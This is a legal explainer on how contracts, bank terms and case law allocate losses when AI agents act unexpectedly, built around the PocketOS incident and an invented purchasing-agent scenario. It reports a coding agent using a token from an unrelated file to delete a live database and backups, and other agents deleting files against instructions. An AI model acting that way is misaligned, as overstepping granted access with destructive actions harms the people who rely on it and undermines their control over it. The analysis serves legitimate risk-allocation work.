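# Who Pays When an AI Agent Does Something Nobody Expected: Allocating the Risk by Contract

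## The problem: losses from agent behavior that nobody predicted

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems toward a goal, choosing the steps itself. Businesses use agents to write and run code, order goods, answer customers and move money. Now and then an agent takes a step that neither its maker nor the business using it predicted, and somebody loses money. A contract can settle beforehand who bears that loss. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, companies still run many agents under contracts written for passive, predictable software.

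### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, it was using Cursor, a coding agent made by Anysphere, for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing. Cursor was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company.

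Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how the agent ran into login details that did not match and tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that programs use as a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token carried authority over everything in the account. The agent used it to send Railway a single command, and nine seconds later the live database was gone, along with the backups stored in the same volume.

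On Saturday morning people arrived to pick up cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. By Monday Railway had recovered the data from a separate set of disaster backups, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The lasting loss was therefore a weekend of disruption and a lot of emergency work for PocketOS and its customers. In his post, written before the recovery, Crane did not put a monetary figure on the loss, but he mentioned that he had contacted lawyers.

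Railway's account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane that nobody had asked for a deletion, but Railway and Crane disagree about the cause. Crane blames Cursor for ignoring its safety rules and Railway for letting one unconfirmed command erase a live database. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who attributed the deletion to a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions. Both have a point. Railway did offer narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Railway's dashboard also delayed every deletion by 48 hours, but the older route the agent used had no delay until Railway added one that week.

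Crane also asked the agent why it acted, and he published its written answer, which he treats as a confession. It deserves less weight than that, because a model generates such text after the event, in response to a question. The command itself, which Crane and Railway both reproduce, is more reliable evidence. The agent's answer still matters for a contract because it quotes a standing rule that forbids destructive "git" commands (commands to a code repository) unless the user asks for them. Read strictly, that rule does not cover deleting a storage volume.

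### The parties and the chain of contracts

An ordinary program follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. An agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and a set of tools and proposes a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next step. A person sets the goal, but often nobody sees the steps before they happen. What the steps can affect depends on the permissions and passwords available to the agent, which at PocketOS gave it more access than anyone there knew.

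The developer is the company that makes the model or the agent product. Where these are two companies, they are called the model developer (here Anthropic) and the agent vendor (here Anysphere). The deployer is the business that uses the agent in its own operations or offers it to its customers. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, lists PocketOS as the deployer. A user is a person or business, other than the deployer, on whose instructions or behalf the agent acts. PocketOS ran the agent for itself, so its case has no separate user. If a bank let customers pay their bills through an agent, the bank would be a deployer and each customer a user.

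A third party is someone who is harmed by the agent and has no contract with the party that caused the harm. The rental companies had a contract with PocketOS but none with Anysphere or Anthropic, so they were third parties to those two. Railway fits none of these roles. It had its own contract with PocketOS and ran the system the agent acted on.

These contracts form a chain. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business may build products on Anthropic's models and offer them to its own customers, and it must judge for itself whether the output suits the purpose and where a human should review it. The agent vendor then sells its product to deployers on terms of its own, and a deployer such as PocketOS has a further contract with its customers. (Anysphere may well have negotiated a private deal with Anthropic. Crane's post also leaves open whether PocketOS had accepted Anysphere's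 public terms or its business contract.)

Each contract binds only its two parties, so a loss has to be passed on through a series of claims. A rental company that lost a Saturday's trade would claim against PocketOS, PocketOS against Anysphere, and Anysphere against Anthropic. Any of these claims can fail, and the company that made it then bears the loss. Skipping a company in the chain is also hard. In its *Master Services Agreement* for business customers, as it stood in November 2026, Anysphere disclaims warranties on behalf of its model suppliers as well as itself. A deployer that claimed directly against the model developer would have to deal with that disclaimer, though a court might not enforce it.

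### What a contract can do with a loss

Five common contract tools are relevant to a loss like this, and these companies' terms include examples of all five.

A warranty is a promise that something is true or will perform to a stated standard. If the promise is broken, the other party can claim for the resulting loss. Anysphere warrants to business customers that Cursor will perform substantially as its documentation describes, and supplies nearly everything else "as is". The warranty therefore helps a customer only if the documentation describes the behavior that went wrong. Crane quotes Cursor documentation that describes guardrails that "can stop" commands that would destroy a live system, but it is debatable whether this wording promises that they will.

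An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss, or the claims that others make against that party. The protected party must show that the loss is of the kind the indemnity describes, but need not show that anyone broke a promise about quality. Anysphere indemnifies business customers against claims that its product infringes somebody's intellectual property, and Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* includes a similar indemnity. Neither would cover a rental company's claim over missing bookings. According to Clifford Chance, standard indemnities do not usually cover what an agent does.

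A liability cap limits how much one party can be made to pay. For business customers, Anysphere caps its liability at the past twelve months' fees, with exceptions for gross negligence, willful misconduct and the indemnities. Anysphere's public *Terms of Service* set the cap at the past six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Under those terms, a customer paying $200 a month could recover at most $1,200, however much damage the agent caused.

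An exclusion of consequential loss, meaning loss that follows indirectly from a breach, rules out whole categories of loss before the liability cap applies. If an agent deletes a database, the cost of restoring it looks direct, while the lost profit on rentals that fall through the next day looks more indirect. Lawyers often dispute the line between the two, and drafters often avoid the dispute by naming the losses they want to exclude. Anysphere's business contract excludes lost data, revenue and profit, "whether direct or indirect", although data loss is one of the most likely losses from a product that can edit and delete data.

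Force majeure excuses a party from performing when an event beyond its reasonable control, typically a flood, war or strike, prevents it. It removes the claim for non-performance but compensates nobody, so the loss stays with the party that suffered it. An agent vendor that relied on it would have to argue that its own product's behavior was beyond its reasonable control, and most vendors would be reluctant to argue that in front of customers.

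Construction contracts also have a clause that gives the contractor more money and time when ground conditions differ materially from what could be expected. This clause is the closest existing model for a loss that neither side foresaw.

### Three meanings of "unforeseeable"

People who call an agent's behavior unforeseeable may mean that they did not know when it would happen, how often it would happen, or that it could happen at all. A contract can easily deal with unknown timing, but it is hard to write one that deals with events nobody knew were possible.

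Suppose testing has shown that an agent that reads invoices misreads an amount once in every 10,000 tasks, at an average cost of $200 per mistake. Over 500,000 tasks a year, that makes about 50 mistakes and $10,000 in losses. Nobody can predict which invoices the agent will misread, but the parties can include the $10,000 in the price.

Now suppose that the same agent might wipe out a data store, at a cost of $100,000 each time, and that the parties' best guess at the rate runs from one in 100,000 tasks to one in 10 million. Over 500,000 tasks they should expect somewhere between five such events a year and one in twenty years. The expected cost lies between $500,000 and $5,000 a year. If the agent costs $400,000 a year, the higher figure is more than the whole fee and the lower one is close to a rounding error. Both parties can describe the event perfectly well. What they cannot agree on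 is a price, because the rate is unknown. (All of these figures are invented.)

The remaining possibility is a kind of event that nobody thought of. In that case, the parties cannot even describe the risk they would be pricing.

Agents were already known to delete things by April 2026, so the PocketOS deletion was not an unforeseen kind of loss, even though it surprised the people involved. Crane had no idea that the token could delete anything, and by his account Cooper's first response was that the deletion should not have been possible. But Crane's own post lists earlier cases, including a Cursor agent that deleted files after its user had told it to run nothing, a user who watched a dissertation disappear, and a deletion that he puts at $57,000. Ten weeks before the PocketOS case, Clifford Chance had given a coding agent deleting a database as an example of a loss that contracts tend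 to exclude. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that from June 2025 Anysphere's terms made users bear all the risks of using the agent's suggestions.

Similar incidents have happened since. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live system for a test one and destroyed a database, only part of which was saved by backups. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

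The other harms on Clifford Chance's list are also familiar: a payment authorized in error, a product at the wrong price, a misleading message to a customer, and a wrong order to a supplier. Human clerks made these mistakes long before there were agents. So most agent losses so far seem to be of known kinds, with only the timing or the rate unknown, and for the expensive ones it is usually the rate. The AI Incident Database lists the PocketOS case as incident 1469, but calculating a rate would also require a count of the tasks that agents finished without trouble. Even then, a rate measured for one model may not hold for its successor, and the April deletion involved Claude Opus 4.6 while the July one involved Claude Opus 5.

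This conclusion is tentative for two reasons. Published cases are a skewed sample, because a deleted database is easy to report, while a new kind of loss may go unnoticed or be mistaken for a familiar one. The classification also depends on how specifically the event is described. "An agent deletes data" was a known risk. It is much less likely that anyone had written down "an agent takes a token meant for web domains from an unrelated file and erases the live database and its backups through an old route with no delay". Broadening or narrowing the description can make nearly any loss foreseeable or unforeseeable. Courts have their own tests of foreseeability, but the parties can choose the level of description themselves, and a good deal of money may depend on their choice.

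### The purchasing-agent example

In an invented example, a retailer pays an agent vendor $400,000 a year for a purchasing agent that handles 500,000 tasks, or 80 cents a task. Leib mentions a similar real experiment, in which the company Andon Labs has given an agent called Luna complete control over hiring, stocking and ordering at a San Francisco shop.

During a shortage, the retailer's agent opens credit accounts with 40 new suppliers and orders far more than the retailer needs. The loss comes to $3.0 million:

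| Part of the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Unwanted stock | $1.8 million |
| Lost profit | $0.7 million |
| Claims by suppliers | $0.5 million |

That is seven and a half years of fees, or the price of 3.75 million tasks.

Nobody told the agent to do this, and no rule forbade it. PocketOS, by contrast, had a standing rule that came close to covering the deletion. The retailer can't point to a broken instruction, and the vendor can't blame misuse by the retailer. No single step is strange, since a human buyer facing empty shelves might well open an account or two with new suppliers. But nobody had pictured 40 accounts and the orders that went with them.

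The example is deliberately borderline, since either the frequency or the kind of loss could be considered unknown. One side could argue that only the frequency was unknown, because a law firm's February 2026 list included wrong orders to suppliers. The other could reply that no list included an agent borrowing forty times in the retailer's name.

The retailer here is the deployer, and there is no separate user. The suppliers have no contract with the agent vendor, so to the vendor they are third parties. A different contract term matters for each part of the $3.0 million loss. The unwanted stock is the most likely to count as direct loss, which would make it subject to the liability cap. Lost profit is the loss that exclusion clauses most often name. Only an indemnity broad enough to include an agent's actions would cover the suppliers' claims.

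## Finding out who pays under the contracts now in use

Under many of the contracts that companies now use for AI agents, the customer bears most of the loss when an agent does something unexpected, according to Clifford Chance in February 2026. The firm was writing for businesses that buy agents, and it describes what agreements "typically" contain without giving a count, so a particular contract may differ. The easiest way to check one is to pick a possible loss and work through the clauses in the order they would apply to a claim. The customer here is the deployer, and the supplier is usually the agent vendor.

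### The standard clauses

A contract claim normally starts with a broken promise, and standard terms contain few promises. Suppliers tend to provide software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy, reliability and fitness for purpose. A warranty tied to the documentation, like Anysphere's, is weakest for unforeseeable behavior, because only someone who had already thought of an agent opening 40 credit accounts would write in the documentation that it will not do so.

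Many suppliers also tell customers in their terms not to rely on the output. This is reasonable enough for a chatbot, because a person can check the answer before acting on it. But Clifford Chance points out that the same wording extends to an agent's actions. By the time the customer can check, the agent may already have paid the wrong company, and the customer may bear the loss even if it configured the agent correctly.

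Even a customer that proves a breach may still not recover all its losses, because most technology contracts exclude lost profits, lost data and "consequential, incidental, indirect, special or punitive damages". According to Clifford Chance, the losses that a defective agent is likely to cause include regulatory fines after an automated compliance failure, revenue lost during disruption, and customers who leave after an error, and many such losses fall into the excluded categories.

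The liability cap applies to whatever is left. The cap is usually the fees the customer has paid, but sometimes it is the fees payable, which can be much higher. Suppose a customer pays $400,000 a year in monthly installments and the agent fails at the end of the third month. The cap is $100,000 if the contract refers to fees paid, and $400,000 if it refers to fees payable for the year.

Claims by third parties are handled separately, under the indemnities. These rarely cover more than intellectual property, and even suppliers that now include AI-generated output attach heavy conditions. But agents often harm third parties in other ways, such as by rejecting a job applicant because of bias or using personal data illegally. Agreements often exclude liability for third-party claims as well, so a customer that has to compensate the applicant has no clear way to recover the money.

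Many agreements also make the customer responsible for complying with the law. Clifford Chance sees a contradiction in this, because the customer sets the agent's permissions and answers to the regulator if the agent exceeds them, but the supplier largely controls whether it does.

The last terms to look for are those on evidence. Contracts written for older software contain little about access to logs, the right to suspend an agent or the supplier's cooperation in an investigation. These terms affect who pays. For example, a customer that has to prove a breach needs a record of what the agent did, and the supplier may be the only one that has it.

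### The purchasing agent under standard terms

Suppose the retailer that lost $3.0 million in the purchasing-agent example has a contract that contains the clauses above and caps liability at the past twelve months' fees, which were $400,000.

The retailer first has to show a breach, but no rule forbade the new accounts. Unless the documentation described some limit that the agent ignored, the vendor can reply that it supplied a purchasing agent and that the agent made purchases, and the retailer recovers nothing.

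Now suppose the retailer can prove a breach, perhaps because the documentation described a spending limit that did not work. The exclusions bar it from recovering the $0.7 million of lost profit. It probably cannot recover the $0.5 million of suppliers' claims either, since the indemnity covers only intellectual property. That leaves the $1.8 million of stock, for which the cap limits recovery to $0.4 million. The retailer bears the other $2.6 million, about 87 percent of the loss.

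A higher cap and narrower exclusions would both help, but at different points. The table shows the most the retailer could recover after proving a breach.

| Liability cap | Recovery with the exclusions | Recovery without the exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| $0.4 million (one year's fees) | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| $1.2 million (three years' fees) | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| $2.0 million (five years' fees) | $1.8 million | $2.0 million |
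| $4.0 million (ten years' fees) | $1.8 million | $3.0 million |

For this loss, deleting the exclusions would not increase what the retailer recovers unless the cap were above $1.8 million, or four and a half years' fees. Raising the cap beyond that would not help unless the exclusions were also deleted. A retailer with limited bargaining power should therefore ask for the higher cap first. A business whose most likely loss is data or revenue should first ask to delete the exclusions, because an exclusion can reduce its claim to zero however high the cap is.

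Neither change helps a retailer that cannot prove a breach. Such a retailer needs an indemnity that covers the agent's actions. If the vendor agreed to cover the suppliers' claims and not count them toward the cap, the retailer would recover $0.5 million without proving a breach and $0.9 million if it proved one.

### The suppliers' case

Suppliers have a serious argument for terms like these. They do not control the customer's data, the permissions it grants or how it uses the agent. Anysphere, for example, had no part in creating the PocketOS token or leaving it where the agent could find it.

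*AI Deliverables and Liability*, a September 2026 post by Morgan Lewis, another law firm, reports that vendors also say AI output is probabilistic and that the customer's inputs can substantially affect it. They find open-ended liability hard to reconcile with their fees, particularly when the damage appears long after delivery.

Suppose the vendor of the purchasing agent has 100 customers like the retailer and so earns $40 million a year. Paying in full for one $3.0 million loss a year would take 7.5 percent of its revenue, which it could probably add to its price, but paying for ten would take 75 percent. A vendor that does not know whether to expect closer to one loss a year or ten has a good reason to want a cap, even if it is confident in its product.

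But this case is much stronger when a customer has given an agent access it never needed than when the agent misbehaves while using exactly the permissions it was meant to have. In the latter situation, the vendor chose the model, tested the agent and wrote its standing rules, and the customer may have had little chance to examine any of that. Morgan Lewis accepts that a blanket disclaimer can leave a customer with a risk it never controlled, and that making the vendor liable for every consequence would turn it into "an insurer of decisions it cannot control".

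The purchasing agent falls somewhere in between. The retailer let the agent act in its name, and the vendor determined how the agent would respond to a shortage, but neither had considered the combination.

### What customers and suppliers are negotiating

Where the terms are negotiable, both Morgan Lewis and Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) recommend assigning responsibility to the party that has control. Mayer Brown's paper covers integrators, the consultancies and other firms that design agents for a company and connect them to its systems. If the company insists on an AI provider against the integrator's advice, the integrator will want to be excused when that provider's product fails. If the integrator selected the products and configured the agents, the company will expect it to take responsibility for the result, at least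 where reasonable design or monitoring could have prevented the failure.

Integrators and their customers argue over how the contract should describe the choice of product. Integrators prefer it to say that they recommended the product and the customer decided to accept it. A customer that agrees to this wording may later find that it has taken responsibility for a product it knew little about.

Mayer Brown concedes that the principle is often hard to apply. An agent's behavior can depend on the quality of the company's data, on unwritten business rules, and on changes that a third party makes to the model. When several of these contribute to a loss, no single party had control. Mayer Brown proposes listing in advance what each side depends on the other to do. To be excused, an integrator would have to report the problem promptly, continue the unaffected work, and complete an analysis showing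 that the customer's failure caused its own. This is sensible, but it covers only the causes that the parties thought to list.

The size of the caps is harder to settle. Integration agreements often have a general cap based on fees and a "super cap", a higher limit for certain categories of loss. In Mayer Brown's view, neither party can model the risk from agents well, because the technology is new and its variability makes it hard to test. Liability may therefore determine how the deal is structured. The integrator can work for an hourly rate and promise no outcome, which leaves the company to pay for any overruns. It can accept a fixed price that includes a premium for the risk. Or the two can set a target budget and share any savings.

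Morgan Lewis gives intellectual property, confidentiality, data protection and regulatory violations as examples of risks that might get a higher cap. The retailer's $1.8 million of unwanted stock fits none of these. A customer that wants a higher cap for an agent's unwanted purchases or deletions will probably have to ask for it specifically.

For work that a vendor produces with AI, such as code or a financial model, Morgan Lewis proposes separating the risk of producing the work from the risk of using it. The vendor would be liable for a security flaw in code it delivers, but the customer would bear the risk of changing the code without retesting it or putting it into an untested environment. The vendor would have to build a financial model to specification, but the customer would be responsible for decisions based on bad data that it supplied.

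This division works because the vendor finishes its work and hands the product over to the customer, who then takes charge. An agent that acts by itself has no handover, since placing the order is both the product and the use of it. The parties could create one by requiring a person to approve certain steps, which would make the customer responsible for what it approved. That would have helped with the 40 credit accounts, but it loses some of the saving that made the agent attractive.

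Other terms limit the loss before anyone has to pay for it. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)*, from October 2025, describes three that go beyond ordinary software contracts:

- A kill-switch right lets the customer suspend the agent immediately, even if the vendor disagrees.
- In shadow mode, the agent runs alongside the existing process without affecting live decisions until its performance has been validated.
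- A retraining window commits the vendor to update or retrain the model within a fixed time after a material problem appears.

The value of a kill switch depends on how quickly the loss happens. It would have been useless at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds, but it could have saved the retailer a good deal of money if somebody had noticed the third or fourth new account. Shadow mode can reveal bad behavior in ordinary conditions, but a trial in a quiet month would not have included a shortage.

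Mayer Brown also recommends giving the company access to logs, records of the agent's decisions and the version of the model in use, both during the contract and for a period after it ends. It suggests that acceptance tests measure performance over an agreed set of cases, since an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt.

Customers and vendors also negotiate who is responsible for compliance. According to Morgan Lewis, customers ask vendors to warrant that an agent complies with current law and to update the agent when the law changes. Vendors prefer to divide the duty based on who controls the training data, the systems around the agent and its final use.

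Many customers will get none of this. Clifford Chance thinks better terms are realistic for high-value or custom-built agents, and for customers whose wider business matters to the supplier. Buyers of off-the-shelf tools may be unable to get them, although the firm expects suppliers to offer better terms as adoption grows, as they did with earlier online software. Morgan Lewis reports that broad disclaimers remain common for standardized products. The remaining protection for these customers is to limit what the agent can do, for example by requiring human review before any irreversible step.

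### The US banks and their customers' agents

Individual customers have even less room to negotiate, as several large US banks showed in October and November 2026. In these cases, the customer uses an agent that the bank does not supply, and the bank runs the system on which the agent acts, as Railway did for PocketOS.

The banks first tried to keep such agents out. On 13 October Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them (Hong 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). Two other banks had similar policies (Albu 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America said it would limit agents' access to deposits until it had established who is liable for a payment an agent authorizes. Citi said it did not let third-party agents log in or carry out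 transactions, although customers could still share read-only data through certain services.

A block stops only the agents a bank can recognize. According to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, banks were finding unvetted agents inside accounts that October, often because customers had handed over their usernames and passwords. Meta, whose Muse agent can read financial accounts, is working on a standard called Poppy that would let an agent identify itself to a company. Until such a standard is widely used, some agents will probably get past the blocks.

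In November, Citi (2026) added a section on those agents to its online user agreement. Citi cautions customers against using them. If a customer gives one access anyway, Citi will consider the agent's actions "as authorized by You". That includes misread instructions, unintended actions and actions beyond the authority the customer gave, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". Citi accepts no duty to investigate, even if an action contradicts the customer's instructions, and makes the customer responsible for monitoring the agent.

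If login details that a customer gave to an agent are then "shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed", Citi also treats anything done with them as authorized. Under these terms, if a customer asks an agent to move $500 into savings and it sends $5,000 to a stranger, the customer bears the loss. The customer also bears the loss if a criminal steals the password from the agent vendor's systems and empties the account, unless the law provides otherwise.

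Citi's definition of an AI agent is also very broad. It includes software that takes "non-autonomous action" for a customer, so even a program that logs in and follows fixed rules could count.

Other banks made similar changes. According to a TechCrunch report of 18 November, summarized in *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), PNC changed its terms that day and Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning. The banks said they would not reverse transactions started by automated assistants, even if the transactions were mistakes.

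Wells Fargo followed on 24 November with a change that affects millions of customers, according to a Wired report cited in Colliander's *Bankerna* (2026). In its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank tells customers that requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Customers accepted the new terms by continuing to use the service.

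With these terms, the banks have extended to software a rule that they already applied to people. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made a customer who let another person use an account responsible for that person's transactions, including those "you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited it. The customer usually knows that person and can try to recover the money from them. If an AI agent is faulty, however, the customer has to claim against its vendor, whose own terms may disclaim responsibility for what the agent does. The loss can then stay with the customer under both contracts.

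Citi's new section does not apply to agents that Citi itself provides through its website or app. The same mistake could therefore have different consequences depending on who supplied the agent. This exemption is narrower than a guarantee, however. It removes the extra responsibility, but the rest of the agreement still applies. Citi promises there to pay for losses if it fails to complete a transfer on time or in the correct amount, with exceptions. For most other losses from using the service, it limits its liability to replacing defective software, unless it was grossly negligent or acted with willful misconduct. A customer whose Citi agent correctly carried out a transfer that nobody wanted might still have trouble recovering the money. (TechCrunch did not establish whether the other banks have a similar exemption, according to Inteligencia.)

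The banks cite security most prominently. Dimon called outside agents "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", and Hong writes that Dimon's remarks followed several incidents in which agents gained unauthorized access to other systems. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and worries that customers won't be able to trace funds an agent has moved. These are real concerns, and a bank has no say in which agent a customer picks or how well the agent's vendor protects a password.

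The banks also have a commercial interest. Albu reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest, which would be good for customers and expensive for banks. Colliander notes that several banks are building their own assistants. These banks would benefit if customers considered outside agents more dangerous. The security concerns may still be valid, but they are a better argument for blocking unknown agents than for making customers pay for every error by one that gets through, especially as the bank may be able to delay or question an unusual payment.

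Scalable Capital, a German bank, instead limited what the agents could do. When it opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026, it required users to approve each trade and barred the assistants from making payments or withdrawing money, as Hong describes. An agent with those limits can still suggest a bad investment. California is examining whether the banks' new terms unfairly shift losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

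## Checking what the law supplies and what it forbids

Colliander notes that the terms of Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase make customers bear an AI agent's mistakes only as far as the law allows. That limit depends on whether the relevant legal rule is default or mandatory. A default rule applies unless the parties agree otherwise, while a mandatory rule applies regardless of what they agree. Anyone drafting a contract for an agent needs to know the default rules to see what follows from leaving an issue out, and the mandatory rules to avoid bargaining for a clause that a court will ignore.

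Both kinds of rule vary by country and sometimes by state. A contract usually names the law that governs it, but consumers often keep the protection of the law where they live, so choosing a convenient law is less useful against them.

### Whose act it is when an agent acts

The few decisions so far treat what an AI system does as the conduct of the business that uses it. The best known is Moffatt v Air Canada, from February 2024. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested applying for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which Air Canada did not allow. In its defense, the airline in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website (quoted in Low, 2024,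 *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

Moffatt won $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The ruling is a modest precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a "low-level decision" that analyzes the problem rather superficially. The ruling also depended on the airline's carelessness, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defense. It also involved a chatbot that only gave information and did not buy anything.

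A German court took a similar view of Google's AI search summaries in June 2026, rejecting the argument that users could check the summaries (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Schneier thinks the same should hold for actions, so that a company is bound by contracts its AI agent makes, just as it is by those its human agent signs.

The comparison is useful, but an employer is generally bound only if it gave the employee authority to sign or led the other side to believe that it had. In the purchasing-agent example, suppliers would argue that the retailer, by putting an agent in charge of ordering, led them to believe the agent had authority to order. It is less clear whether that argument extends to opening credit accounts.

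The retailer cannot avoid a contract merely because no employee saw the orders. Ohio's electronic transactions statute, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. Nearly every US state has adopted a version of the same uniform act.

### Mistakes that the other side should have noticed

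In many legal systems, a party can escape a contract made by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake. When two programs make the contract, it is hard to say who knew what. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through an algorithm. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems cut off the flow of market prices, and B2C2's algorithm sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades. According to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), a majority of four judges held that Quoine had no right to reverse them.

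The majority focused on what B2C2's programmer knew because an algorithm generally does only what its programmer set it to do, as RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the algorithm's offer, and whether he was trying to exploit that. The relevant period ran from the writing of the program until the contract was formed, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*. The majority found that the programmer lacked the necessary knowledge. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would instead have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

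Quoine is a limited guide to AI agents because it concerned a deterministic algorithm. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) defines such an algorithm as one that always gives the same output for the same input and cannot develop its own responses. An agent built on a language model usually meets neither condition, so its makers' expectations may reveal very little about a particular order.

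In July 2024, the United Nations' commission on trade law adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a set of rules for automated systems that states can enact (UNCITRAL, 2025). Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Factors in identifying that person include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user cannot avoid attribution solely because the result was unexpected.

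Article 8 softens this. It prevents the other party to the contract from relying on an action if two conditions are both met:

- The party that used the system could not reasonably have expected the action. This is an objective test, so real surprise is not enough. A retailer that had read about purchasing agents placing wild orders might fail it.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect the action. This protects a supplier that had no reason to suspect anything.

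The retailer would probably fail on the second condition. The 40 credit accounts were strange only as a group, and each supplier saw just one of them. A supplier that received an ordinary order from a new customer could rely on it, but one that received an order for ten years' worth of umbrellas would be in a weaker position.

Article 8 covers programming errors and outside interference as well as systems that work as designed, but not a person's typing mistakes. The parties can override it by agreement. If it applies, the retailer can deny owing the supplier for the goods, but the article itself does not award anyone compensation.

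Even this protection is optional, because UNCITRAL put article 8 in square brackets, so a state can adopt the Model Law without it. The Model Law itself has no legal force until a state enacts it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that in August 2025 the European Commission was considering whether to use the Model Law or develop voluntary contract terms, and that an outside study was due in 2026.

Businesses can adopt similar rules by contract without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses for this purpose. The European Law Institute had not approved the draft, which is dated 28 May 2026. In one version, a party is automatically free of any outcome that the contract defines as unexpected. In another, the party remains bound unless it gives prompt notice,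 which seems fairer to a supplier that has already loaded a truck.

Such a clause binds only the companies that agreed to it. The retailer could put one in its contracts with regular suppliers, but its agent dealt with 40 new suppliers, probably on their own standard terms. The retailer should therefore expect to have to pay those suppliers for the stock. The Model Law leaves the retailer's claim against the agent vendor entirely to other law.

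### Why the excuse doctrines seldom help

A vendor facing that claim might hope to be excused because nobody could have foreseen what its agent did. In English law, frustration ends a contract when an event that neither party caused makes performance impossible or radically different from what they agreed. A similar US doctrine, impracticability, excuses a party when something happens that both sides had assumed would not, if that party was not at fault and had not accepted the risk.

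Courts apply both doctrines narrowly. In Davis Contractors v Fareham (1956), a builder had agreed to finish 78 houses in eight months. Labor shortages stretched the work to 22 months and made it much more expensive. The House of Lords still held the builder to the agreed price, because hardship and extra cost alone did not release it from the contract.

An agent's mistake fits even less well. A vendor whose agent placed 40 sets of unwanted orders was not prevented from performing, since the agent was running the whole time. The vendor would also face the same objection as with force majeure, that its own product caused the problem. The retailer can still accept the stock and pay for it, even though it does not want to.

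These doctrines only release a party from duties it has not yet performed. Like force majeure, they do not compensate anyone for a loss. If a court declared the agent contract frustrated the day after the shortage, the vendor could stop providing the agent, but the retailer would still have lost $3.0 million. Parties who want an agent's unexpected behavior to change who pays need to write that into the contract.

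### Which losses are too remote

If the retailer can prove a breach, the law limits which of the resulting losses it can recover. This limit comes from Hadley v Baxendale, an English case of 1854 that US courts also follow. A mill stopped when its crankshaft broke, and a carrier was late delivering the shaft to the engineers who were to copy it. The mill's owners could not recover the profit they lost during the delay, because the carrier had no reason to know that the mill had no spare.

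Under Hadley, a claimant can recover two kinds of loss. The first is loss that follows from the breach in the usual course of things. The second is loss that both parties could reasonably have contemplated, when they signed, as a probable result of the breach. To recover the second kind, the claimant must usually have told the other side about some special circumstance.

English courts ask whether the parties could have contemplated that type of loss, and do not require them to have imagined how it would happen. This helps customers, because unwanted stock is an obvious result of a purchasing agent buying too much, even though nobody pictured 40 credit accounts. Ordinary lost profit may qualify too. In Victoria Laundry v Newman (1949), a laundry whose boiler arrived late recovered its usual profits, but not those from some exceptionally lucrative dyeing contracts that the seller knew nothing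 about.

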